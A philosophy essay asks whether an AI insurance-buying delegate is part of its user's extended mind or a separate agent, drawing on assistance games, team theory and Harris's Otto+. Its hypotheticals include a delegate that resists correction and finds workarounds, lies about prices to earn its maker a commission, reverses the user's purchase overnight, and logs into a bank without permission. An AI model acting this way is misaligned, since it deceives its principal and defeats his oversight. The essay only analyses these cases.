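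This looks like the behaviour of an optimizer, but a simple program that always buys the cheapest policy would also have chosen C. We can tell the two apart by changing the price of A, much as the experimenters moved the mouse's cheese. If A falls to $580, flood cover costs $70 more than C. A delegate that values the cover at $80 switches to A, while the simple program still buys C.

If the delegate switches to another route when one is blocked, we have good evidence that it is weighing costs against benefits. But Inga's planning implant would pass the same test while searching only for what she wanted, so the test shows that a system has an objective but not whose objective it is.

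We learn more when Otto corrects the delegate. With A back at $600, he notices what it is about to buy and tells it that flood cover is worth $150 to him. If the delegate was trying to estimate his preferences, it replaces $80 with $150 and buys A. If it has a fixed objective that values flood cover at $80, it still chooses C. If Otto then forbids it to buy C, it might look for another cheap policy without flood cover, or show him a comparison that doesn't mention floods. We can't then explain its behaviour by what Otto wants, or even by a mistake about what he wants.

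The delegate would show evidence of a separate objective if it ignored the correction and also kept finding new ways around it, as Inga's steering implant did. Ignoring the correction wouldn't be enough by itself. A notebook entry also stays the same until Otto crosses it out, and well-trained rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

If the delegate accepts the correction, we have no evidence of a rival objective. But a good insurance broker would also apologise and get Otto the policy he wanted, and nobody would conclude that she was part of him. So although refusing the correction can reveal a second agent, a delegate that accepts it may still be one.

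### A delegate with only its principal's objective

A defender of the extended mind could reply that a faithful delegate has no objective of its own, only its principal's, so step 1 doesn't apply to it.

Researchers have a precise model of such a delegate. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both try to maximize the same quantity:

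the expected sum, over all time steps t, of γ^t R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world at that step, a_H is what the human does, and a_R is what the robot does. R is the reward, θ is what the human wants, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. The human knows θ from the start, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value and has to learn the rest from what the human does.

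In Otto's case, θ includes the $150 value he places on flood cover. The delegate's estimate of $80 might be the average of two values it considers equally likely, $10 and $150. Without more information, it buys B. If it asks Otto first, there is a 50% chance that he will say $150, and it can then buy A and make him $50 better off. Asking is therefore worth $25 on average, so the delegate should ask unless Otto would pay more than that to avoid the time and annoyance of answering.

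This explains why a faithful delegate accepts correction without a separate rule telling it to obey, because Otto's remark is evidence about the quantity it was already trying to maximize. But Otto can't approve in advance everything the delegate acts on. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an environment with about 10^400 possible settings of θ, which it presents as closer to the variety of real people's goals than earlier small examples.

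Otto and his delegate also share an objective only in a limited sense, since their payoffs are always equal but their goals have different contents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if a robot learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, we don't want the robot to want coffee. Similarly, Otto wants his flat insured against floods, while his delegate wants him to get whatever he wants and would stop seeking the insurance as soon as he no longer wanted it.

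The model treats the human and the robot as two agents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as a two-player game with identical payoffs, and contrast it with the principal-agent models of economics, in which an employee has their own desires and the employer has to set incentives. In an assistance game, conflict can come only from the robot's ignorance of θ. The identical payoffs remove one reason for counting two agents, but the human and the robot still know different things and choose separately.

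One of their examples shows how much this matters. A human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that assumed the human was acting alone would infer a preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. So the human does better to make one of each, which loses 0.04 now but gains 3.2 later if the robot correctly infers that the preference is slight.

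One person may need to leave himself detailed information because he knows things now that he won't know later. For example, Otto writes an entry in more detail than he needs at the time because he knows he will have forgotten everything else when he reads it. So although people don't usually have to send hints to a part of their own mind, the need to send them isn't enough to show that there are two agents.

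### An algorithm that counts one agent

Kenton and colleagues applied their algorithm to an assistance game in which a human and a robot each make two decisions. The algorithm assigned all four decisions to a single agent. This looks like strong support for counting a faithful delegate and its principal as one agent.

They say that the answer is incorrect. The algorithm groups decisions by the goals they serve, so it counts agents correctly only if different agents have different goals. They had assumed this to prove that the algorithm works, but it is false in an assistance game, where the players share a payoff. The algorithm would merge any two players with the same payoff, including two people. They hope to find another way to separate agents who share a goal.

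So we can't use the result as evidence that Otto and his delegate are one agent, or their rejection of it as evidence that there are two. They call the result incorrect because they began with a diagram that had two agents in it, which assumes an answer to the question we are asking.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a system whose number of agents depends on how much detail the description includes. In a common design for learning systems, an actor chooses what to do and a critic predicts how much reward each choice will bring. The actor's goal is to follow the critic's advice and the critic's goal is to predict accurately, so a detailed description has two agents. If some of the variables are left out, the description has one agent pursuing reward. They consider both descriptions accurate. If we accept calling such a system one agent, then finding two agents in a detailed description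 of Otto and his delegate doesn't rule out a broader description with only one.

### Treating the pair as one decision-maker

Economists have studied a similar situation in team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed. They define a team as a group whose members want the same outcome but have different information. Because the members' interests never conflict, we can work out the best rules for the group as if one decision-maker were choosing for everyone.

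Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove something like this for assistance games. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both the human and the robot see, and who gives each of them a rule for choosing an action based on what they know. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. The two-player game therefore reduces to a single-player problem, which is easier to solve than most problems in which several players have private information.

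More recent work also treats the pair as a unit in some ways. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes solving an assistance game as finding a "team strategy" for the human and the robot. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) introduces the pair as two cooperative agents but measures their performance against the best joint policy.

A defender of the extended mind could take the coordinator as a reason to count Otto and his delegate as one agent, but the coordinator isn't Otto. Unlike Otto, it doesn't know what flood cover is worth to him, so it has to give him a rule that covers every possibility, such as "if the cover is worth more than $100 to you, say so". If the proof supports counting any single agent, that agent is a hybrid with both Otto and the delegate as parts, which would not make the delegate part of Otto.

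The proof would also work for two people. Suppose two friends are carrying a sofa downstairs, and only the one in front can see the steps. They want the same thing but know different things, so we could calculate their best joint plan as if one person were in charge, even though they would still be two people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that finding the best pair of policies isn't the same as solving the game in practice, because real players have no coordinator. If two plans are equally good, the friends may follow different ones and drop the sofa.

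We should read little into the number of decision-makers in a model of assistance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Fern and colleagues in which the assistant is the only decision-maker and the human is part of its environment. If we counted agents by counting decision-makers in that model, Otto would not be an agent. Researchers choose how many decision-makers to include based on what they want to calculate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a decision-maker because they wanted to study how people teach.

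### Bargaining with someone else's preferences

The reply about faithful delegates also assumes that the best delegate for Otto shares his objective. This can be false when the delegate has to bargain.

Suppose the insurer asks $100 extra for flood cover but would accept $75 to avoid losing the sale. Otto values the cover at $150, so a delegate with exactly his preferences would pay $100 rather than go without, and an insurer that knew this could refuse to lower the price. A delegate that values the cover at only $80 will walk away at $100. An insurer that can see this has a reason to lower the price to $75. If it does, Otto gets the cover for $25 less than he would have paid.

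Economists call this strategic delegation. Otto might deliberately choose a delegate that values flood cover less than he does, and it would serve him well because its objective differs from his. Step 1 then applies to the delegate after all, since its objective isn't Otto's. But Otto chose that objective and benefits from it, which makes the delegate very different from the steering implant.

The delegate's objective does not become Otto's, even at a higher level, just because he adopted it as a means to his own. People use human negotiators in the same way. A company may send its most stubborn lawyer to a negotiation because she hates to concede anything, and her stubbornness is still hers even though it serves the company's purpose.

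### The delegate's own notebook

Many AI agents now write and consult their own records while they work. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) apply Clark and Chalmers's conditions to such records, with the agent in Otto's place. They argue that a memory store can be part of an agent's working memory only if consulting it is quick compared with a step of the agent's reasoning. A lookup takes about 100 microseconds in a store that runs inside the agent's own program, and about 110 milliseconds in one reached over a network.

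Khan and Lipizzi tested how the speed of a memory store affects an agent by limiting the time it could spend on memory each turn. With the fast store, the agent checked what it had already done and repeated none of 12 actions. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, it had no time to look anything up and repeated 7.2 of the 12 on average. This shows that access to the store affects what the agent does, but not that the store is part of anything's mind. Khan and Lipizzi say their claim about working memory depends on accepting a functionalist view.

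Fast access wasn't enough to meet the other conditions either. In another of their tests, agents wrote up to 17 notes but consulted them only once during the task, whereas Otto consults his notebook constantly. Khan and Lipizzi considered the conditions met when separate code made the agent check its records before every action.

If we apply these conditions to Otto's insurance, the $80 figure is a note in the delegate's notebook. The delegate consults it whenever it compares two policies, and acts on it without question. Otto has never seen it. So if the note is part of anyone's memory, it is more plausibly part of the delegate's than Otto's. This supports the second-agent objection, because something other than Otto now uses a notebook the way Otto uses his.

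It isn't conclusive, because one record can serve two agents. The delegate also stores Otto's address and the date his old policy expires. Otto gave it both and asks for them when he needs them. These could be his beliefs and also the delegate's, if it has beliefs. Only the notes the delegate made for itself and never shows him seem to belong to it alone.

A lasting store would also weaken one of Goldstein and Levinstein's reasons for doubting that AI agents have beliefs, that each session starts from nothing. The store in Khan and Lipizzi's experiments was temporary, but a delegate that looked after Otto's insurance for ten years would need a lasting one. The more the delegate remembered between jobs, the more stable its beliefs could become, and the harder it would be to dismiss it as a series of unconnected conversations.

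### Acting beyond one's authority

A delegate can exceed its authority without having aims of its own, by misunderstanding its instructions or pursuing its principal's objective too eagerly. If Otto's delegate logged in to his bank without permission to find proof of his address, it would be exceeding its authority for his sake. Parts of a person can also do things the person hasn't authorised, as the anarchic hand does when it undoes a button. And a delegate that never exceeded its authority might still be a second agent, as a reliable secretary is.

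The lawsuit Amazon v. Perplexity raises the question of authority in a different form. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Amazon was likely to show that the assistant entered these accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed.

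A court's decision on whether the customer's permission is enough to let the assistant use Amazon would not depend on whether the customer and the assistant are one agent or two. Amazon could object to the assistant even if it were part of the customer, because a website can also restrict what customers do themselves, for example by banning them from copying its prices automatically. And if the court decided that the customer's permission was enough, the same reasoning might also cover a friend who had the password, even though the friend is a separate person.

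Calling the assistant the customer's "agent" in court wouldn't settle the question either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that computer scientists define agency differently from lawyers and economists. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes a standard legal definition, in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. This definition assumes two people and requires the agent's consent, which software can't give. A delegate could therefore fail to be Otto's agent in law and still have an objective he doesn't share.

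## A ship's navigation team: a larger agent that includes both

Otto and his delegate could be separate agents that together make up a third, hybrid agent, without the delegate being part of Otto. Similarly, each sailor on a ship is part of the crew but not part of any other sailor, and the crew does things that no sailor does alone.

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the best-known study of such a crew, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes how a team navigates a US Navy ship he calls the USS *Palau*.

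### Fixing the ship's position

When the ship is near land, the team works out its position every few minutes. Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the ship, with telescopic sights for measuring direction. Inside, a recorder keeps the time and a plotter works at the chart. A fix goes roughly like this:

1. The plotter chooses three landmarks, and the recorder tells the bearing takers by telephone which ones to find.
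2. The recorder gives a signal, and the bearing takers read off the direction of each landmark.
3. They report these bearings by telephone, and the recorder writes them in a log.
4. For each bearing, the plotter draws a line on the chart through the landmark. The ship must be somewhere on that line.
5. Two lines are enough to give a position, and the third is a check. The three lines usually form a small triangle, and a large one suggests that somebody has made a mistake.
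6. From the ship's course and speed, the plotter estimates where it will be at the next fix, and chooses landmarks that will be visible from there.

A bearing taker may know the direction of a lighthouse without knowing where the ship is, and the plotter can find the ship on the chart without having seen the lighthouse. Hutchins therefore credits the calculation to the team. Once the lines are on the chart, the plotter also knows the ship's position, but did only part of the work that produced this knowledge.

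The team can also find another way when one is blocked. On one approach to harbour, the ship's main compass failed, and the team had to work out each bearing by adding four numbers. At first they did the sums in different orders and got in each other's way. After a few dozen bearings they settled into a stable division of the arithmetic, which nobody had planned. The team itself looks like an optimizer by the definition used for delegates.

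### Otto and Otto+

Keith Harris (2019) argues in *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?* that people use "the extended mind" for two claims. One is that Otto's own beliefs are partly in his notebook. The other is that those beliefs belong to a distinct agent, which Harris calls Otto+, made up of Otto and the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers usually write as if they mean the first claim, since they say that *Otto* believed the museum was on 53rd Street. But they also say that Otto himself is best regarded as a system that includes external resources. Harris therefore takes their "Otto" to refer to what he calls Otto+. He accepts that Otto+ has the belief but denies that Otto+ is Otto.

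Miyazono (2016), in *Does Functionalism Entail Extended Mind?*, reaches a similar view from John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, although he doesn't know the language. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Many functionalists reply that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system, including the rulebook, does. Miyazono thinks they should likewise say that the entry in Otto's notebook may be a belief, but that the believer is the system of Otto and notebook together.

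Miyazono uses this idea to answer Sprevak, who argued that functionalists must accept absurd claims about what people believe. Suppose Mark takes a book off a shelf that happens to contain the sentence "Alpha Centauri A is bigger than the sun." It is absurd to say that Mark now believes this, but Miyazono finds it less absurd to say that the system of Mark and the book does. Miljana Milojević objects that Mark and a book he has just picked up don't form a system at all. She seems right, and her objection applies to any proposed larger agent. Putting two things together isn't enough to make them one agent, so we need an account of what joins them.

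Harris thinks Otto+ also settles some old disputes. Critics said Otto has to look up the address, while Clark said he just recalls it. According to Harris, Otto looks it up and Otto+ recalls it. The phonebook problem also becomes less serious, because Otto+ can believe thousands of numbers that Otto doesn't, just as a group can know more than any of its members.

### The cheat, the crew and the illness

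Harris gives three reasons for denying that Otto+ is Otto. One is an example from Aizawa, in which Otis is supposed to be studying organic chemistry but instead copies his textbook onto notecards and consults them during the exam. If the notecards were part of his mind, he would apparently know organic chemistry and deserve to pass. This is hard to believe, even if he consciously endorsed every card, has cheated from the same notebook for years and also uses it outside exams. Harris concludes that Otis doesn't know the subject, although a larger agent, Otis+, may.

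The example is less decisive than it looks, because Otis may just not understand what is on the cards. Someone who has memorized a Latin text may not understand it either, although the words are certainly in their mind. The example would be stronger if Otis understood everything on the cards but couldn't remember it. We might then be more willing to say that he knew it.

Harris also compares Otto with the crew of the *Palau*. The sailors take part in the team's thinking, but nobody thinks a bearing taker grows to include the rest of the team. Harris suggests that a person with a notebook is the smallest case of such a team, with one human member, so Otto shouldn't be thought to include his notebook either.

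But there is a special reason no sailor can be the team. If one were, the others would have an equal claim, and several different people can't all be the same thing. Otto's notebook has no such claim, because it isn't a candidate for being anybody. The comparison works better for a delegate. If relying on the delegate made Otto identical to the pair, then the delegate, which relies on Otto to learn what he wants, might seem to be identical to the pair too.

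Harris's remaining reason is that the notebook doesn't cure Otto's Alzheimer's disease. If it were as much a part of his memory as Inga's brain is of hers, he would no longer have a serious memory problem once he started using it. It seems more accurate to say that Otto still has the problem and the notebook helps him cope, even though Otto+ can have a good memory.

A defender could answer that the disease affects only Otto's biological memory. Someone with an artificial leg has still lost a leg but may walk well, and we don't credit the walking to a larger agent. The notebook also contains only what Otto thought to write down, so he could still have a memory problem even if it were part of his mind.

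### Does Otto survive the notebook?

Milojević accepts that the belief belongs to the system made up of Otto and his notebook, but argues that this system *is* Otto. She relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity, on which someone today is the same person as someone in the past if overlapping chains of memories, intentions and other mental connections link them in the right way. Otto's memories and wishes carry over to the system, so on this theory Otto has become the system.

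Parfit's theory also requires that the chain not branch. Suppose surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with your memories. They are two people, so they can't both be you, and neither has a better claim than the other. Harris replies to Milojević that the notebook causes branching too. After Otto starts using it, there is still a man with a failing memory who reads the notebook with his eyes, and there is also Otto+. Both are continuous with the earlier Otto, so Otto+ isn't the same person as him.

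If branching stops Otto+ from being the earlier Otto, as this reply claims, it also stops the man with the failing memory from being the earlier Otto. *Why the Self Does Not Extend* (Harris, 2020) accepts in a footnote that this follows from Parfit's theory. Otto would apparently cease to exist by taking up a notebook, which is much harder to believe than that his mind extends.

Milojević avoids the branching by denying that there are two people. She says that once Otto has become the larger system, the narrower one is no longer a person, just as you minus a small piece of your brain are not a second person. Harris answers that the larger system depends on the living man. A coupled system exists only while its parts do, and one of those parts is the organism that made up Otto by itself before he had a notebook. It would be strange if that organism stopped making up a person because it gained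 a notebook.

Another view, associated with the philosopher Robert Nozick, is that Otto is whichever later candidate continues him best. That might be Otto+, which has more of Otto's old information. But Harris points out that the man with the failing memory continues Otto's decline, whereas Otto+ suddenly has an excellent memory. The man also has to remember to carry the notebook and know how to use it. Harris concedes that some version of this view might let the self extend in a few cases.

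If the best candidate is the man, Otto also continues to exist on this view, so it seems to support Harris's position better than Parfit's theory does. With a delegate, the choice between the man and the pair is easier still. The delegate has habits of searching and bargaining that Otto never had, and it can keep working while he sleeps, so the pair is a less natural continuation of Otto than the man alone.

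### How many hybrids?

Most of us rely on several devices, and if each creates a new agent, someone with two phones and two computers might be part of four other agents as well as being one. Harris replies that we depend on few things as closely as Otto does on his notebook. He admits this isn't enough, because two phones could each be constantly available, so he adds that there need be only one hybrid, made up of the person and everything they are coupled to.

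That works for phones that serve only one person. But suppose Otto and Inga share a delegate that manages insurance for both of them. If everything coupled together makes up one hybrid, Otto and Inga belong to the same one, even if they have never met, and so does everyone else who uses that delegate. We could say that each person forms a separate hybrid with the delegate as a shared part, much as one person can sit on two committees. But then we are counting agents by the arrangements people make, and we still need to know which arrangements are enough to form an agent.

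### What makes a group an agent

*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives conditions for agency that could help here. For them, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it to change things, and the ability to process both and act on them. These conditions are undemanding, since a simple robot that finds fallen cylinders and stands them up can meet them. A group is an agent if, as a group, it meets these conditions reliably rather than by luck.

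Members who are each consistent can produce an inconsistent group. Suppose three officers vote on whether to enter a harbour, and agree to enter if, and only if, the tide is high enough and the visibility is good. One thinks both conditions hold, another thinks only the tide is high enough, and the third thinks only the visibility is good. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority votes against entering. To be a consistent agent, the group needs a way of forming judgments that doesn't copy the majority on every question.

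One way is to let different members settle different questions and then draw the conclusion from their answers. Otto and his delegate could do this. Flood cover is still worth $150 to Otto and still adds $100 to the price. Suppose he wrongly thinks it adds $200, while the delegate knows the price but estimates the cover's value to him at $80. Alone, each would choose B, the policy without flood cover. If they use Otto's figure for the value and the delegate's for the price, they buy A.

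The pair therefore reaches a decision that neither member would have reached alone. This gives some reason to treat it as an agent, especially if it works this way for years and we can predict its purchases better by considering the pair as a whole than by considering either member. For a single purchase, treating the pair as one agent adds little, because we could just as well say that Otto and the delegate exchanged information and then agreed.

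A notebook can't take part in such a decision. It might contain the right price, but it has no judgment about which policy to buy that could be combined with Otto's. Otto already meets List and Pettit's conditions without it, and every aim that Otto+ has comes from him. The idea of a larger agent therefore fits an optimizing delegate better than the notebook Harris designed it for. But it fits because the delegate is an agent too, so anyone who accepts the larger agent has also accepted most of the second-agent objection.

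### When the members want different things

A group can survive some disagreement about aims, although team theory assumes that its members want the same outcome. Otto, for example, chose a delegate that valued flood cover less than he did, yet both carried out one plan.

Dishonesty is more damaging. Suppose the delegate's maker earns a commission on B, and the delegate therefore tells Otto that flood cover costs $200. Their method now leads them to buy B. The pair is still consistent, but the delegate has given it a false premise. List and Pettit accept that a group may need to give its members incentives to report honestly. The *Palau*'s team also has some protection because a false bearing usually makes the triangle larger. Otto has only one source for the price, so he would see no sign of the error.

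The delegate could also ignore the arrangement. Otto buys A, and overnight the delegate cancels it and buys the $510 policy without flood cover. Otto changes it back, and the delegate undoes the change another way. No single objective explains what the pair does, and the pair fails List and Pettit's conditions because it doesn't reliably act on any settled view.

A person remains one agent despite internal conflict. Ainslie's smoker has the same body and memories whichever interest wins. Otto and the delegate form one agent only because of the way they work together, so when the delegate works against Otto, the larger agent no longer exists.

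### An AI that is called part of the self

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, seem at first to reject the idea of a larger agent. Their view, "AI as Part of Self", is that we should treat AI as a working component of an individual's own cognition, not just as a partner. They think AI safety researchers are wrong to treat AI only as an external thing to control, because it already shapes what people notice and which options they consider.

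But the arrangement they recommend, which they call symbiotic cognition, has two parties. They define it as a "coupled epistemic unit" in which a human and an AI do different kinds of mental work and each constrains the other. The human sets goals, makes value judgments and interprets the context, while the AI finds patterns and works out probabilities. At one point they describe the aim as stable coordination between "heterogeneous cognitive agents". They distinguish their view from extended cognition, which they describe as artifacts extending an individual's mind.

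Parts of one self can constrain each other, as the planning and habit systems in a brain may do. But Gutoreva and colleagues describe the AI as constraining the person, not another part of the person. The person keeps the goals and values and has to go on judging what the AI produces. This arrangement is much closer to a navigation team than to a notebook.

Some of their evidence also suggests a new agent rather than an extended self. They cite the biologist Michael Levin, who thinks that a self is bounded by the region it can measure and act on, and that this boundary can grow when an organism joins with other systems. His view seems to support an extended self, but the examples they take from him include cyborgs and animals made from the cells of several organisms, which he describes as *new* agents. Harris could describe Otto+ the same way.

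Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring the coupling by the mutual information between the human's decisions and the AI's, meaning how much knowing one helps you predict the other. The measure is the same in both directions, so it can't show that the AI is part of the human any more than that the human is part of the AI. It may not even show that they form a good team, because someone who copied every suggestion would score highly, and Gutoreva and colleagues warn against surrendering judgment in this way.

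They consider the objection that real coordination needs two parties with goals of their own, which an AI may not have. They answer that they are concerned with how the combined system behaves, whatever the AI is like inside. That answer is reasonable in defense of a larger unit, but it doesn't help show that the AI is part of the person's self. They also admit that their claims, which are mainly about chatbots, may not apply to agents that work independently for long periods. A delegate that buys insurance overnight is such an agent, and Otto can hardly constrain it while he is asleep.

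Their argument therefore supports the idea of a larger system that includes both the person and the AI. Their main practical point still holds, because how the two work together can cause harm even if neither is part of the other.

### The person stays the same size

Accepting Harris's view means giving up what made the extended mind exciting. Harris admits that "extended mind" becomes a misnomer, because nobody's mind extends. Otto can join a larger agent that remembers or negotiates better than he does, but taking up a notebook doesn't improve his own memory, and hiring a delegate doesn't make him a better negotiator.

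This affects what Otto can take credit for. A bearing taker can be proud of the team's work without claiming to have plotted the ship's position. If Otto and his delegate get a good price for flood cover, Otto can be pleased with the result without having become good at bargaining. We also can't answer the worry about Theodore's AI adviser by saying that its reasoning is his own, because he may belong to a system that reasons well about morality while reasoning no better himself than before.

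The distinction between Otto and the hybrid also affects how we should judge damage to the delegate. J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos have argued that if a self can extend into a device, tampering with the device can be a form of personal assault. On Harris's view, damaging the delegate wouldn't be an assault on Otto, though it might be one on the hybrid. He thinks we may still have reason to care deeply about what happens to such hybrids, because their mental lives are continuous with ours.
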